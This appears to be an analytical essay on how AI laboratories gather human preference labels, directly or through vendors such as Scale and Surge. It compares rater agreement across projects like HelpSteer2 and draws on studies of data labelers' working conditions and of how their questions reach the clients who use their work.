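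Two other results suggest that the workers may have shared an interpretation of the task that differed from the experts'. The experts' alpha among themselves was 0.52, almost the same as the workers', so random answering by one group can't easily explain the low correlation. The screened workers' scores also correlated significantly with those of workers from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted participants. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', above the top of the workers' interval, so it was possible to match the experts' standard.

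The workers had met the experts' standard in the entry test, but they answered a different question in the later task. People who pass one test of judgment may not do well on another, even when both concern summaries. A laboratory that screens raters would therefore need to compare some of their real work with researchers' labels, especially for preference comparisons, where it can't look up the right answer. If the labels differ, researchers could ask a few raters how they understood the question.

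### Discussion, understanding and conformity

Having raters explain their choices to one another can also raise agreement. Nangia and colleagues cite a 2016 system called MicroTalk, in which a worker justified her answer, read a justification by another worker or an expert, and then reconsidered. Its developers found that this significantly improved accuracy at identifying relationships stated in a text. In Revolt, a 2017 system that Manam and Quinn describe, workers who had labeled an image differently read one another's descriptions before labeling it again. Gooding and colleagues cite research in which even expert judges of summaries needed meetings to resolve their differences before their ratings were reliable.

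A rater may change her answer because a colleague pointed out something she missed, or only to end the argument. Both raise agreement, so the 95% agreement among OpenAI's researchers on comparisons they had discussed can't show which happened.

Suppose two raters each independently choose the answer the researchers intended 75% of the time. They agree on 62.5% of comparisons at first (0.75² + 0.25²), then discuss every disagreement until one of them changes their answer, which brings their agreement to 100%. If the rater who changes is random, they still choose the intended answer only 75% of the time. If the rater with the intended answer wins 80% of the arguments, they choose it 86% of the time (0.5625 + 0.8 × 0.375). To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to label the comparisons without hearing the discussion.

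To learn why raters changed their answers, researchers could first ask them to relabel the same comparisons privately. A rater who had agreed only to avoid conflict could then return to her first choice. But a rater who keeps the new answer may just be remembering what the group decided.

New comparisons are a stronger test because raters have no group answer to remember. After discussing the tenant's deposit, raters could separately judge summaries of a post about a canceled flight. The fuller summary might get an unimportant date wrong in one pair and the refund amount wrong in another. A rater who had understood the researcher's reasoning would choose the fuller summary in the first pair but not necessarily in the second, whereas a rater who had only learned to prefer fuller summaries would choose it both times. Repeating the test with more new comparisons a few weeks later would show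 whether the lesson had lasted.

The experiment would also need a group of raters who looked at the comparisons a second time without discussion, since people often catch their own mistakes. Another group could read a researcher's written explanation. If that group did as well as the raters who had discussed the comparisons, a laboratory could save its researchers' time by circulating explanations instead of holding calls.

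Some of the crowdsourcing experiments used parts of this design. Dow and colleagues based their main results on first drafts of later reviews, so workers could not raise their scores by making the corrections an expert suggested. In Nangia and colleagues' tutorial, workers received immediate feedback on the first quiz but not on the second, which tested whether they could apply the criteria to new examples.

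A rater's judgments on new comparisons still can't show that she believes the rule she is applying, because she may think the researchers are wrong and follow it only because that is her job. This matters only if the data is meant to record raters' own opinions.

An experiment on preference comparisons would also need to be large, because the likely gains are small. Researchers would have to label about 1,800 comparisons per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in researcher-rater agreement from 73% to 77% at the 5% significance level. They would need more if some raters were consistently better than others, as they were in 2020. Detecting a rise from 65% to 75% would take only about 330 comparisons per group.

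### The case for withholding contact

Researchers sometimes refuse to answer questions so that everyone works from the same instructions. For *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) hired freelance web designers to build pages that Google could compare with model-generated ones. They sent the designers written guidelines and "declined all follow-up questions". The eighteen designers who took part typically spent three to five hours on each page. The paper doesn't explain the refusal, but its aims for the dataset included consistent guidelines and uniform time and investment across pages.

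The designers were not raters, but the same reasoning applies to raters. If one person learns from a researcher that small factual errors don't matter, her labels will follow a different rule from everyone else's. The raters who ask the most questions may also be the most confident English speakers, or live in a convenient time zone. Other laboratories can't reproduce a year of conversations as easily as they can reuse written instructions.

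Keeping raters from talking with researchers makes the most sense when the raters are testing a finished model. A researcher who helped build the model usually hopes it wins, and may reveal this when she answers a question about a close comparison. Raters who have talked with her could then favor the model's style, even without knowing which outputs it wrote.

But people can understand the same instructions differently. WingIt workers read the same sentence, yet some gave prices in dollars and others in rupees. Leviathan and colleagues report that most of their designers completed the work without further guidance, but designers can finish a page even if they misread what the researchers wanted.

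A laboratory can keep much of the benefit of both approaches by sending every answer to all raters in writing and applying it from the next batch onward. The live conditions in WingIt worked similarly, adding each answer the requester approved to the instructions for later workers. Similar items judged before the answer would still have labels based on the old rule, so the laboratory would have to find those items and pay for new labels. For the final test of a model, it could freeze the instructions and stop answering questions about individual comparisons.

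## How Scale and Surge pass instructions and questions between laboratory and raters

A laboratory that buys labels through a vendor usually gives up direct contact with raters in exchange for help with recruiting, paying and checking them. Few clients have described this arrangement in detail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA, which bought most of its labels from Scale.

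### From contract to delivery

The laboratory first has to find a vendor with available raters. Vendors tend to favor customers with large budgets or influential names, and they often discount the first batches to attract new customers. The laboratory may have to book raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Scale schedules raters much as a laboratory schedules computing jobs, so a customer that finds a gap in its instructions can't always postpone the work while it rewrites them.

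The textbook's example is a six-week contract worth about $500,000. If the six weekly batches were the same size, each would cost about $83,000, and a misreading that went unnoticed for two weeks would affect a third of the labels. Starting with smaller batches reduces this loss, and customers expect to throw away a larger share of the early data. They hope to see the labels improving their model by the fourth or fifth week.

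The laboratory also needs to tell the vendor what is wrong with the labels. If its training software isn't ready, the laboratory's team may take a long time to find out whether a batch was useful. A chat room with raters would do little to shorten this delay, because the researchers would not yet know what to correct.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook, says vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver the data they owed until customers threatened legal or financial action.

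The table shows what researchers typically see at each step and what stays with the vendor. Asterisks mark entries inferred from how the work is organized. The other entries draw on at least one client's account. A contract can give researchers more access than the table shows.

| Step | What researchers see | What may stay with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | price, schedule, skills required | how it divides raters among clients* |
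| Recruitment | entry requirements, number of raters | why it chose or rejected each person* |
| Training | their own instructions and examples | extra advice from its trainers |
| Questions | cases the project manager raises | questions that its support staff answer |
| Review | labels that pass | reviewers' corrections and reasons* |
| Delivery | labels and any comments requested | raters' names and work for other clients* |
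| Complaint | new or corrected labels | what its staff told the raters* |

### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2: higher agreement without documented contact

Scale screened and trained the raters for NVIDIA's first dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Candidates were given preliminary assignments, including a check of their English, and a training course that ended with a test on 35 responses. About 200 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least two people then reviewed each annotation, and NVIDIA checked the data again after delivery.

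The instructions told raters that NVIDIA was building a large language model and wanted to know how changes affected its performance. A vendor can therefore tell raters who wants the labels and why, as well as the rules for producing them.

Raters could take questions to Scale's support staff at any hour, or to discussion channels run by trained moderators. They could also report concerns through an anonymous hotline. NVIDIA's next paper repeats this description almost word for word, so it probably came from Scale and is best treated as the vendor's description of itself. Neither paper mentions a way for raters to reach NVIDIA's researchers.

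For the second dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used about 1,000 raters and had at least three people score each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, Scale added two more raters. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance).

Here D is the average squared difference between two raters' scores, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. The results are therefore not comparable with the chance-corrected rates for OpenAI's projects, which count all disagreements equally.

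Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by kappa, was 0.465 in the initial data. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and Scale improved the process, and to 0.791 after NVIDIA removed the responses on which raters still disagreed most. Agreement on the other four attributes also rose. Coherence went from 0.169 to 0.387 and then 0.428. Its figures are low partly because the stronger models wrote mostly coherent responses, which left less variation for raters to agree about.

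The improvements included clarifying how the instructions applied to unusual cases. For example, raters needed to know whether a response's coherence depended on earlier turns in the conversation, and how to score helpfulness when the user's request was unclear. NVIDIA's researchers worked out these points with Scale, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did so on calls or in writing, or whether raters' questions prompted the clarifications.

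Agreement between raters rose considerably with no documented direct channel to the researchers, which counts against the view that contact is necessary. It is less clear whether raters moved closer to the researchers' judgment, because Wang and colleagues report only how often raters agreed with one another.

Rater agreement also cannot be compared between HelpSteer2 and the first HelpSteer, because only one person rated each response for the first dataset in 2023. The starting figure of 0.465 comes from early work on HelpSteer2 itself.

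Reward model scores are another reason to take vendor-mediated labels seriously. Meta's language model Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on the test RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a reward model must score the better one higher. Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% after training on the first HelpSteer and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's data, although some of Anthropic's raters could contact its researchers over Slack.

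That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contact. Anthropic's data was about two years older and contained responses from weaker models, and NVIDIA trained on scores for several attributes instead of simple choices. NVIDIA's researchers have since criticized RewardBench because correct and incorrect answers sometimes differ in formatting and because GPT-4 chose some of the correct ones. But the result shows that labels can train a strong reward model even when a vendor handles the raters.

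### How much of the rise came from filtering

Scale and NVIDIA also improved HelpSteer2 by discarding about half of all annotations. Scale removed the work of raters it considered untrustworthy and raters who often disagreed with others. Where five people had scored a response, only the three closest scores were kept.

A second release from the same project shows how much such filtering can raise measured agreement. Besides scoring responses, raters had said which of two they preferred and how strongly, on a scale from −3 (one is much better) to 3 (the other is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the raw preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar answers to each comparison and dropped the 10% of comparisons in which even those three were more than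 two points apart. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped comparisons with an average preference that rounded to zero.

No rater changed an answer or learned anything between the first figure and the last. Some of HelpSteer2's rise from 0.465 to 0.706 must come from the same kind of filtering, but the paper doesn't separate that from the effect of the clarified instructions.

The filter could even make guesses look reliable. Suppose three raters each pick one of the six options at random. All three answers will be within two points of one another in 60 of the 216 combinations (28%). If the researchers keep only those comparisons, weighted kappa will be about 0.8. NVIDIA's raters were clearly not guessing, since their answers agreed well beyond chance before filtering and the filter removed only 10% of comparisons. Still, a high kappa after filtering is weak evidence that raters understood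 what the researchers wanted.

Filtering can also discard the most careful answer. Suppose a summary of the tenant's post includes all the important details but gives her deposit as $90 instead of $900. Four raters miss the error and prefer this summary to a shorter, accurate one. A fifth rater notices the error and strongly prefers the shorter summary. The filter keeps three of the first four raters' answers and drops the fifth rater's.

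In a chat room, a rater who noticed an error could have pointed it out to everyone. The vendor-mediated process offered a partial substitute, because raters wrote a justification for each preference and NVIDIA received these along with the labels. A researcher who read that rater's justification would see the problem, but with thousands to read, the researcher might never get to it, and the rater couldn't tell whether anyone had read it.

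### Surge's managed service and the same twenty people

Vendors offer different levels of involvement, sometimes to the same client. *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) used Surge in two ways to test a system that writes stories of about 3,500 words from a detailed outline.

For their main comparisons, Yang and colleagues wrote the task themselves, and Surge's workers judged pairs of passages on plot, relevance to the outline and interest. Agreement among the workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.42, which is still fairly low but better than in an earlier study of story generation, where it was mostly below 0.1. The researchers thought the improvement was probably due to both Surge's workers and a more focused task.

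A second experiment was harder to organize. Twenty people each wrote a story premise, edited the outlines that two systems produced from it, and then judged the stories. The same people had to return for all five phases because only the person who wrote a premise could judge whether the story matched what they had in mind.

The researchers gave this job to Surge's managed service, which built the task from their instructions and brought back the same 20 people for all five phases. The researchers expected each person to work for 30 to 45 minutes, and Surge charged $1,000, including the workers' pay. At the $20 an hour the researchers aimed to pay in the main comparisons, the workers would have earned $200 to $300 in total. If Surge paid a similar rate, most of the money paid for setting up and running the experiment.

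The people who wrote the premises judged that the new system's passages followed their intentions better 80% of the time, compared with 17% for the older system. The paper publishes no agreement rates for this experiment, so it can't show whether Surge's management made judgments more consistent.

Participants could also leave comments, and some were specific enough to help a researcher improve the system. One person complained that the system had confused Liberius, a country she had invented, with Liberia. Another noticed that a character's two daughters had disappeared between the outline and the story. So reports of unexpected problems can reach researchers through a vendor if the researchers ask for written comments. The paper doesn't mention any follow-up questions, which might have revealed, for example, whether the error about the country bothered the writer more than a dull plot would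 have.

Surge may also choose the workers. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a study of how to evaluate chatbots, a Surge employee picked 125 people because they had done well on earlier projects. The researchers had compared Surge's workers with students and Mechanical Turk workers, and used Surge for the full study partly to get the data on time. They noted that Surge's workers earned about $20 an hour and the others about $10, which might explain some of the difference in performance.

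An employee who has seen hundreds of people's work can probably choose raters better than a researcher who has only a short test. But the researcher then depends on the employee's idea of good performance. A rater who did well by closely following an earlier client's rules might apply those rules to the next project.

### What researchers may lose

The biggest advantage of a vendor is scale. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged responses to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Raters needed relevant degrees for the scientific prompts and software engineering experience for the coding prompts. If each person asked one question a week and a researcher needed five minutes to answer it, answering them all would take about 530 hours a week, or the full-time work of 13 researchers. Not everyone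 would have worked in the same week, but the close contact that OpenAI had with 40 raters was clearly impractical here.

Working at this distance left Wang and colleagues unsure why raters managed by two companies judged responses differently. Scale managed raters for the general, scientific and coding prompts, while a company called Translated managed them for the multilingual ones. Scale's raters most often called one response "better" than the other, but the most common result in the multilingual data was close to a tie. Wang and colleagues wondered whether Scale "might explicitly or implicitly train annotators to give more strong judgments". They also suggested that the multilingual prompts might have been easier, which would have made the responses more alike.

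The researchers were guessing how their own raters had learned the task. They would have known if they had trained the raters themselves, and a direct channel would have let them ask. They could perhaps also have asked Scale, but the paper reports no answer.

The difference could matter for training. One method in *HelpSteer2-Preference* multiplies the usual loss by the strength of the preference:

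loss = −m log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ),

where *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If one vendor encourages raters to choose "better" where another would accept "slightly better", each of the first vendor's comparisons counts twice as much, even though the raters may see the same difference in quality.

Researchers may also not know who rated what. In the clearest documented case, OpenAI's 2019 project, Scale removed poor raters without showing the researchers how. NVIDIA's researchers knew more about who rated HelpSteer2. They knew that any two raters had seldom judged the same responses, so they probably received some code identifying each person. Such a code would let them find a rater with unusual preferences, but not ask her about them.

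The other losses are mostly inferred. A project manager might pass on a ruling without the reason for it, leaving raters unsure how to apply it to a slightly different case. The HelpSteer papers give no example of this, and the HelpSteer2 instructions are often detailed enough to prevent it. For instance, raters should judge a response to a nonsensical conversation by how well it deals with the situation, and should prefer a model that admits it has no internet access to one that makes up facts.

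Rules this specific may well have come from problems that raters or reviewers encountered. If so, some reports of unforeseen cases reached the people writing the instructions. But the researchers can't know how many similar reports stopped with a moderator who thought the answer was obvious.

Raters on the 2025 project could also object to a comparison by marking neither response as valid. NVIDIA removed the comparison if even one rater did this, even when all the others had chosen a winner. This gave each rater some of the power that OpenAI's researchers had hoped in 2019 to give theirs with the Andon cord, though only over one item at a time. Removing bad comparisons kept them out of the training data but did not by itself correct whatever had produced them.

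Answers may also be slower, but there is little evidence either way, and none of these papers reports response times. A question that has to go from a rater to a moderator, a project manager and a researcher will probably take longer to answer than one asked in a shared chat room. However, a moderator who already knows the answer may reply while the researcher is asleep.

### The market by 2026

Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* reported that, by early 2024, some of the first laboratories to use RLHF had moved from Scale to other vendors or built their own systems for collecting data. It listed Surge, Invisible, Prolific and Toloka among Scale's smaller competitors. Newer companies, such as Mercor, recruit professionals to write and judge material in their own fields.

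In June 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A laboratory's instructions to a vendor can reveal much about what it wants from its next model, so Meta's competitors had a reason to move such work to other vendors. Direct channels between researchers and raters could also put confidential information at risk, because a researcher who explains a ruling may reveal more than the ruling itself does, and the rater may work for a competitor the following month.

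Hiring raters directly avoids some of these problems. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists, either directly or through vendors. xAI calls its in-house raters "AI tutors". Employees can learn one laboratory's standards over a long period, and the laboratory decides how much to tell them.

"In-house" can be misleading, though. Interconnects used it for the InstructGPT raters, who were contractors and whose direct channel depended on the team being small. A laboratory with hundreds of raters on its payroll would probably need managers and moderators too, and a rater's question could get no further than them, as can happen at a vendor.

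## What vendor raters say about reaching the people who use their work

NVIDIA's description of the help available to Scale's raters probably came from Scale. Raters' own accounts come mostly from interviews with academics and journalists. Three detailed academic studies mainly cover people who label images, a different job from choosing between two summaries. But these labelers also follow a distant client's instructions and work for companies and platforms much like those that supply raters.

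### How far a question travels

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed two image-labeling companies in 2019, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with labelers, managers and engineers. Both companies hire people from poor or vulnerable groups, and the one in Sofia works only with refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

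In Buenos Aires, a labeler with a question asked a reviewer. A reviewer who didn't know the answer asked the team leader, who could ask a quality analyst, who could ask the client. If the reviewer, team leader and analyst each answered three quarters of the questions they received and passed on the rest, one question in 64 would reach the client. The other 63 might all have received good answers, but the client wouldn't know that anyone had asked them.

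In Sofia, a labeler named Ali answered questions over Slack and checked his colleagues' work. On one project, the labelers outlined damage in photographs of cars. Ali did not know what the client planned to do with the outlines, and said he hadn't asked because the instructions contained everything he needed. Only the company's founder had a rough idea of their purpose, which was probably a tool for insurers. Ali could therefore show a colleague where to outline a dent, but he couldn't say whether a slightly loose outline would matter.

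In another project, labelers sorted photographs of faces by sex, age and ethnicity. Ali considered the task easy and thought nobody had asked him a question about it. But two people can easily disagree about whether a stranger is over 65, so the labelers may have understood the categories differently without asking. A client could mistake their silence for evidence that the instructions were clear.

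The labelers did not generally complain about being cut off from clients. Most found the labels obvious. When a prospective client let them invent their own categories for vehicles at a gas station, some felt overwhelmed and tried to guess what the client would want instead of choosing for themselves. A short conversation with the client would probably have helped them more than the freedom to choose.

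*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) covers a company in Argentina and three online platforms operating in Venezuela. It draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients' staff. The two studies share some interviewees, including the founder in Sofia, so they are not fully independent. One platform task was close to a preference comparison, since workers had to pick the better of two lists of search suggestions.

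The Venezuelan workers had no way to send feedback to clients. At the Argentine company, workers' concerns went through managers, and Miceli and Posada report that they "hardly ever reach requesters", meaning the clients. But the company's largest client worked with it more closely. That client paid for extensive training and wrote instructions with the company's project managers and team leaders, who then answered the labelers' questions. Managers who had helped write a rule could presumably explain it better than Ali could.

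Clients often updated their instructions, but not always in time. In one task, workers had to identify sexual content in images. The client then added videos without changing the instructions, which confused some workers. The client may not have meant to withhold an explanation, but until a new version arrived, each worker had to decide how a rule about a single picture applied to a whole video.

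### A dispute over dry grass

For *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022), three Google researchers interviewed 25 labelers in India, ten industry managers and other experts, and twelve people whose work relied on labeled data. Most of the labelers had worked on images for self-driving cars. One of them, a mechanical engineering graduate, described a dispute about roadside grass.

The labeler's team had labeled the grass and submitted the images. The client rejected the work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, although the original guideline had not asked for this. The labeler said the difference was visible in summer, but the images covered all seasons. He also argued that the difference sometimes didn't matter, because the car would stay at least 30 centimeters from any object it detected and so would never reach grass behind a fence.

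At these companies, a problem normally went from the labeler to quality checkers and the team leader. It reached the client only if nobody lower down could resolve it, and the client's answer came back through the project leader. In this case, someone dismissed the labeler's argument as laziness. The paper doesn't specify whether that was a manager or the client, so it is unclear whether the people who wanted the distinction ever heard the labeler's argument against it.

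The labeler may have been wrong, since the client may have wanted gravel labeled consistently for a reason unrelated to where the car could drive. If so, an engineer could have explained the reason in a few minutes, and the team could have applied it to other unclear images. If the labeler was right, the client was paying for a distinction it didn't need.

His critics had some reason to be suspicious, because dropping the distinction would have saved him work. A rater who asks whether she can ignore small errors in dates would also save work if the answer were yes. People who do a task all day are likely to notice which rules are pointless, but they also benefit when a client drops a rule. A researcher who hears the argument directly can judge it on its merits, while a manager with a deadline may dismiss it as a complaint.

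Another labeler suggested adding a magnifying-glass icon to a client's software, and the client added it. He was the only one of the 25 to describe such a success. His suggestion was probably easier to accept because it made the software more convenient without challenging the client's judgment.

It is unclear how quickly clients answered questions. Team leaders usually began the day by explaining any updates, and labelers corrected the errors that checkers had found the day before. Labelers might therefore have waited no more than a day for an answer that someone at the company could give.

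Only two of the twelve people who used the labels thought contact with labelers was unnecessary. More believed that knowing how people produced the data would improve its quality, but they knew little about who the labelers were or how they worked.

### Raters who judge language models

Some laboratories have vendors manage their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that "data work platforms" are responsible for engaging and managing the people who work on its projects. According to SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, AI developers rarely disclose whether they use their own staff or intermediaries.

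Raters may know equally little about the developers. The Verge interviewed more than two dozen data workers for Josh Dzieza's 2023 article *AI Is a Lot of Work*, which covered work for companies including Surge and Remotasks, a division of Scale. The workers described deep secrecy about what they were doing and why, according to a summary in *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*.

Scale also owns Outlier, a platform where people write prompts and grade models' answers. Nieman Lab lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Scale's customers. A rater wouldn't know from that list whose model she is judging, or whose idea of a good answer she is supposed to apply.

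Confidentiality can also limit what managers tell workers. In one of the Argentine company's projects, labelers had to photograph their own identity documents for a system that would detect fakes. Some were uneasy and asked questions, and a manager recalled having to reassure them without revealing too much about the client's plans, because the company had signed a confidentiality agreement.

Other raters know who the client is. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company, supplies raters for Gemini, Google's chatbot. These raters could originally skip prompts outside their expertise. Google then changed the guidelines to say, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." TechTwisted's *Google Contractors Required to Rate Gemini AI Responses Beyond Their Expertise* describes the change, citing internal documents that TechCrunch obtained. Raters could still skip incomplete items,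 or harmful material that required a special consent form.

According to All Global News, one rater objected internally that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". After TechCrunch published its story, Google replied that it was "constantly working to improve factual accuracy in Gemini", which doesn't explain the change.

Google may have had a good reason for this. It may have thought, as WebGPT's researchers did, that raters were skipping too many prompts, and someone without medical training can still judge whether an answer about a rare disease is clear. But a rater who doesn't know whether Google wants her to judge the facts or only the writing may reward an answer that sounds confident but is wrong.

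Accounts like these show that a problem occurred but are poor evidence of how common it is. The Guardian spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic employees for *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, but thousands of people do this work. Raters with a grievance have more reason to contact a reporter, and those who fear for their jobs may stay silent. The survey of InstructGPT's raters probably had the opposite bias.

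Academic surveys can have a similar problem. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed data workers in Kenya through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective. People who join such a group may be more dissatisfied than others, or better informed about their rights.

### Why a rater may not ask

A rater who can reach the right person may still decide not to ask a question because she isn't paid for the time it takes. Suppose she earns $3 for each comparison and usually finishes one in ten minutes. If she spends 20 minutes describing a problem and waiting for a reply, she loses $6. The answer may help a hundred other raters, but only she loses pay. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2020 by paying raters by the hour.

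Pay per task can also encourage questions if the client refuses to pay for work it considers wrong, because losing $6 by stopping to ask is better than losing the pay for 20 comparisons. But raters have this incentive only if they realize they might be misreading the instructions and expect a useful answer in time.

Hourly pay or a salary doesn't give raters time to talk to researchers if managers set strict targets. One labeler in India had a daily target that rose in stages from 30 images to 65, not counting corrections to rejected work. Rachael Sawyer, a rater at GlobalLogic, had dozens of tasks a day and about ten minutes for each, according to Briefly's summary of the Guardian's article. A five-minute exchange with a researcher would have taken about half the time she had for a task.

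Dismissing raters for low scores can make it risky for them to disagree. For example, a vendor might remove anyone who matches fewer than 80% of its gold labels, when a tenth of those labels depend on a mistaken rule. A rater who matches 88% of the other labels would score 89% overall if she also followed the mistaken rule (0.9 × 88% + 10%). If she followed her own judgment, she would score 79% and lose the job. Her safest choice is to apply the rule and say nothing, which raises measured agreement but leaves the mistake in place.

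Clients often threatened workers explicitly. One set of instructions that Miceli and Posada collected told workers to give their individual opinion, then warned that anyone providing "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". A worker who disagreed with the client could not know whether her opinion would count as low quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. A warning like this gives even raters with strong views good reason to follow the instructions.

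A banned worker could lose both unpaid earnings and future income. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, and the platforms did not pay out until a worker had accumulated between $5 and $12. Anyone banned just before reaching a $12 threshold would lose about 60% of an average week's earnings. One worker said her platform income was her only way to pay for insulin.

Many of these workers asked one another for help instead. They used Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn colleagues about faulty tasks, and wrote guides in Spanish because they had trouble with the English instructions. This helped workers, but a client might see only that fewer people were choosing a task, without learning that its software was marking correct answers wrong. The guides also explained how to avoid bans and keep accuracy scores high, which doesn't always give the client what it needs. As in the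 WingIt experiment, one worker's guess could become a rule for others without the client checking it.

Raters who complain about working conditions may have further reasons to be cautious, though much of the evidence consists of unproven allegations. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint that GlobalLogic had illegally silenced raters who wanted to discuss their pay. One team leader said the company introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey. In September 2025, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic after several complained about differences in pay, according to an AFP report that sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted in *New Report by AFP*. The order of events doesn't prove that the complaints caused the dismissals.

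A lawsuit also accused Scale of widespread wage theft, according to a December 2024 SFGate report cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). None of these allegations shows that a company punished someone for asking what an instruction meant. But a rater who has seen colleagues lose their jobs may not trust a manager to treat a question about the instructions differently from a complaint.

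Vendors can reduce the risk by letting raters appeal. NVIDIA's 2025 paper reports that Translated, which managed its multilingual raters, lets them speak to a human representative and appeal bad ratings or disciplinary decisions. An appeal could reveal a faulty gold label if the reviewer can change the label as well as the rater's score. The description of Translated's process is the client's, and the paper gives no figures on how many raters appealed or won.

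### Direct and relayed feedback at IBM

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of workers over about a year. Both groups created conversations for testing language models by asking a model questions, selecting relevant passages from a set of documents, and correcting the model's answers. One group worked for the same organization as the researchers and communicated with them directly. The other worked for an outside annotation service, whose representative relayed all instructions and feedback.

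The group with direct contact produced better conversations, spent more time on the task, and thought better of the software, but it produced fewer and less varied conversations. This supports the view that relaying feedback through an intermediary loses useful information, at least in complicated work that involves writing and editing as well as judging.

But the researchers paid the first group by the hour, while the second had an incentive to complete more tasks. That difference alone could explain why the first group worked more slowly and carefully. The groups also had different employers, and the main task was to create conversations rather than choose between two outputs.
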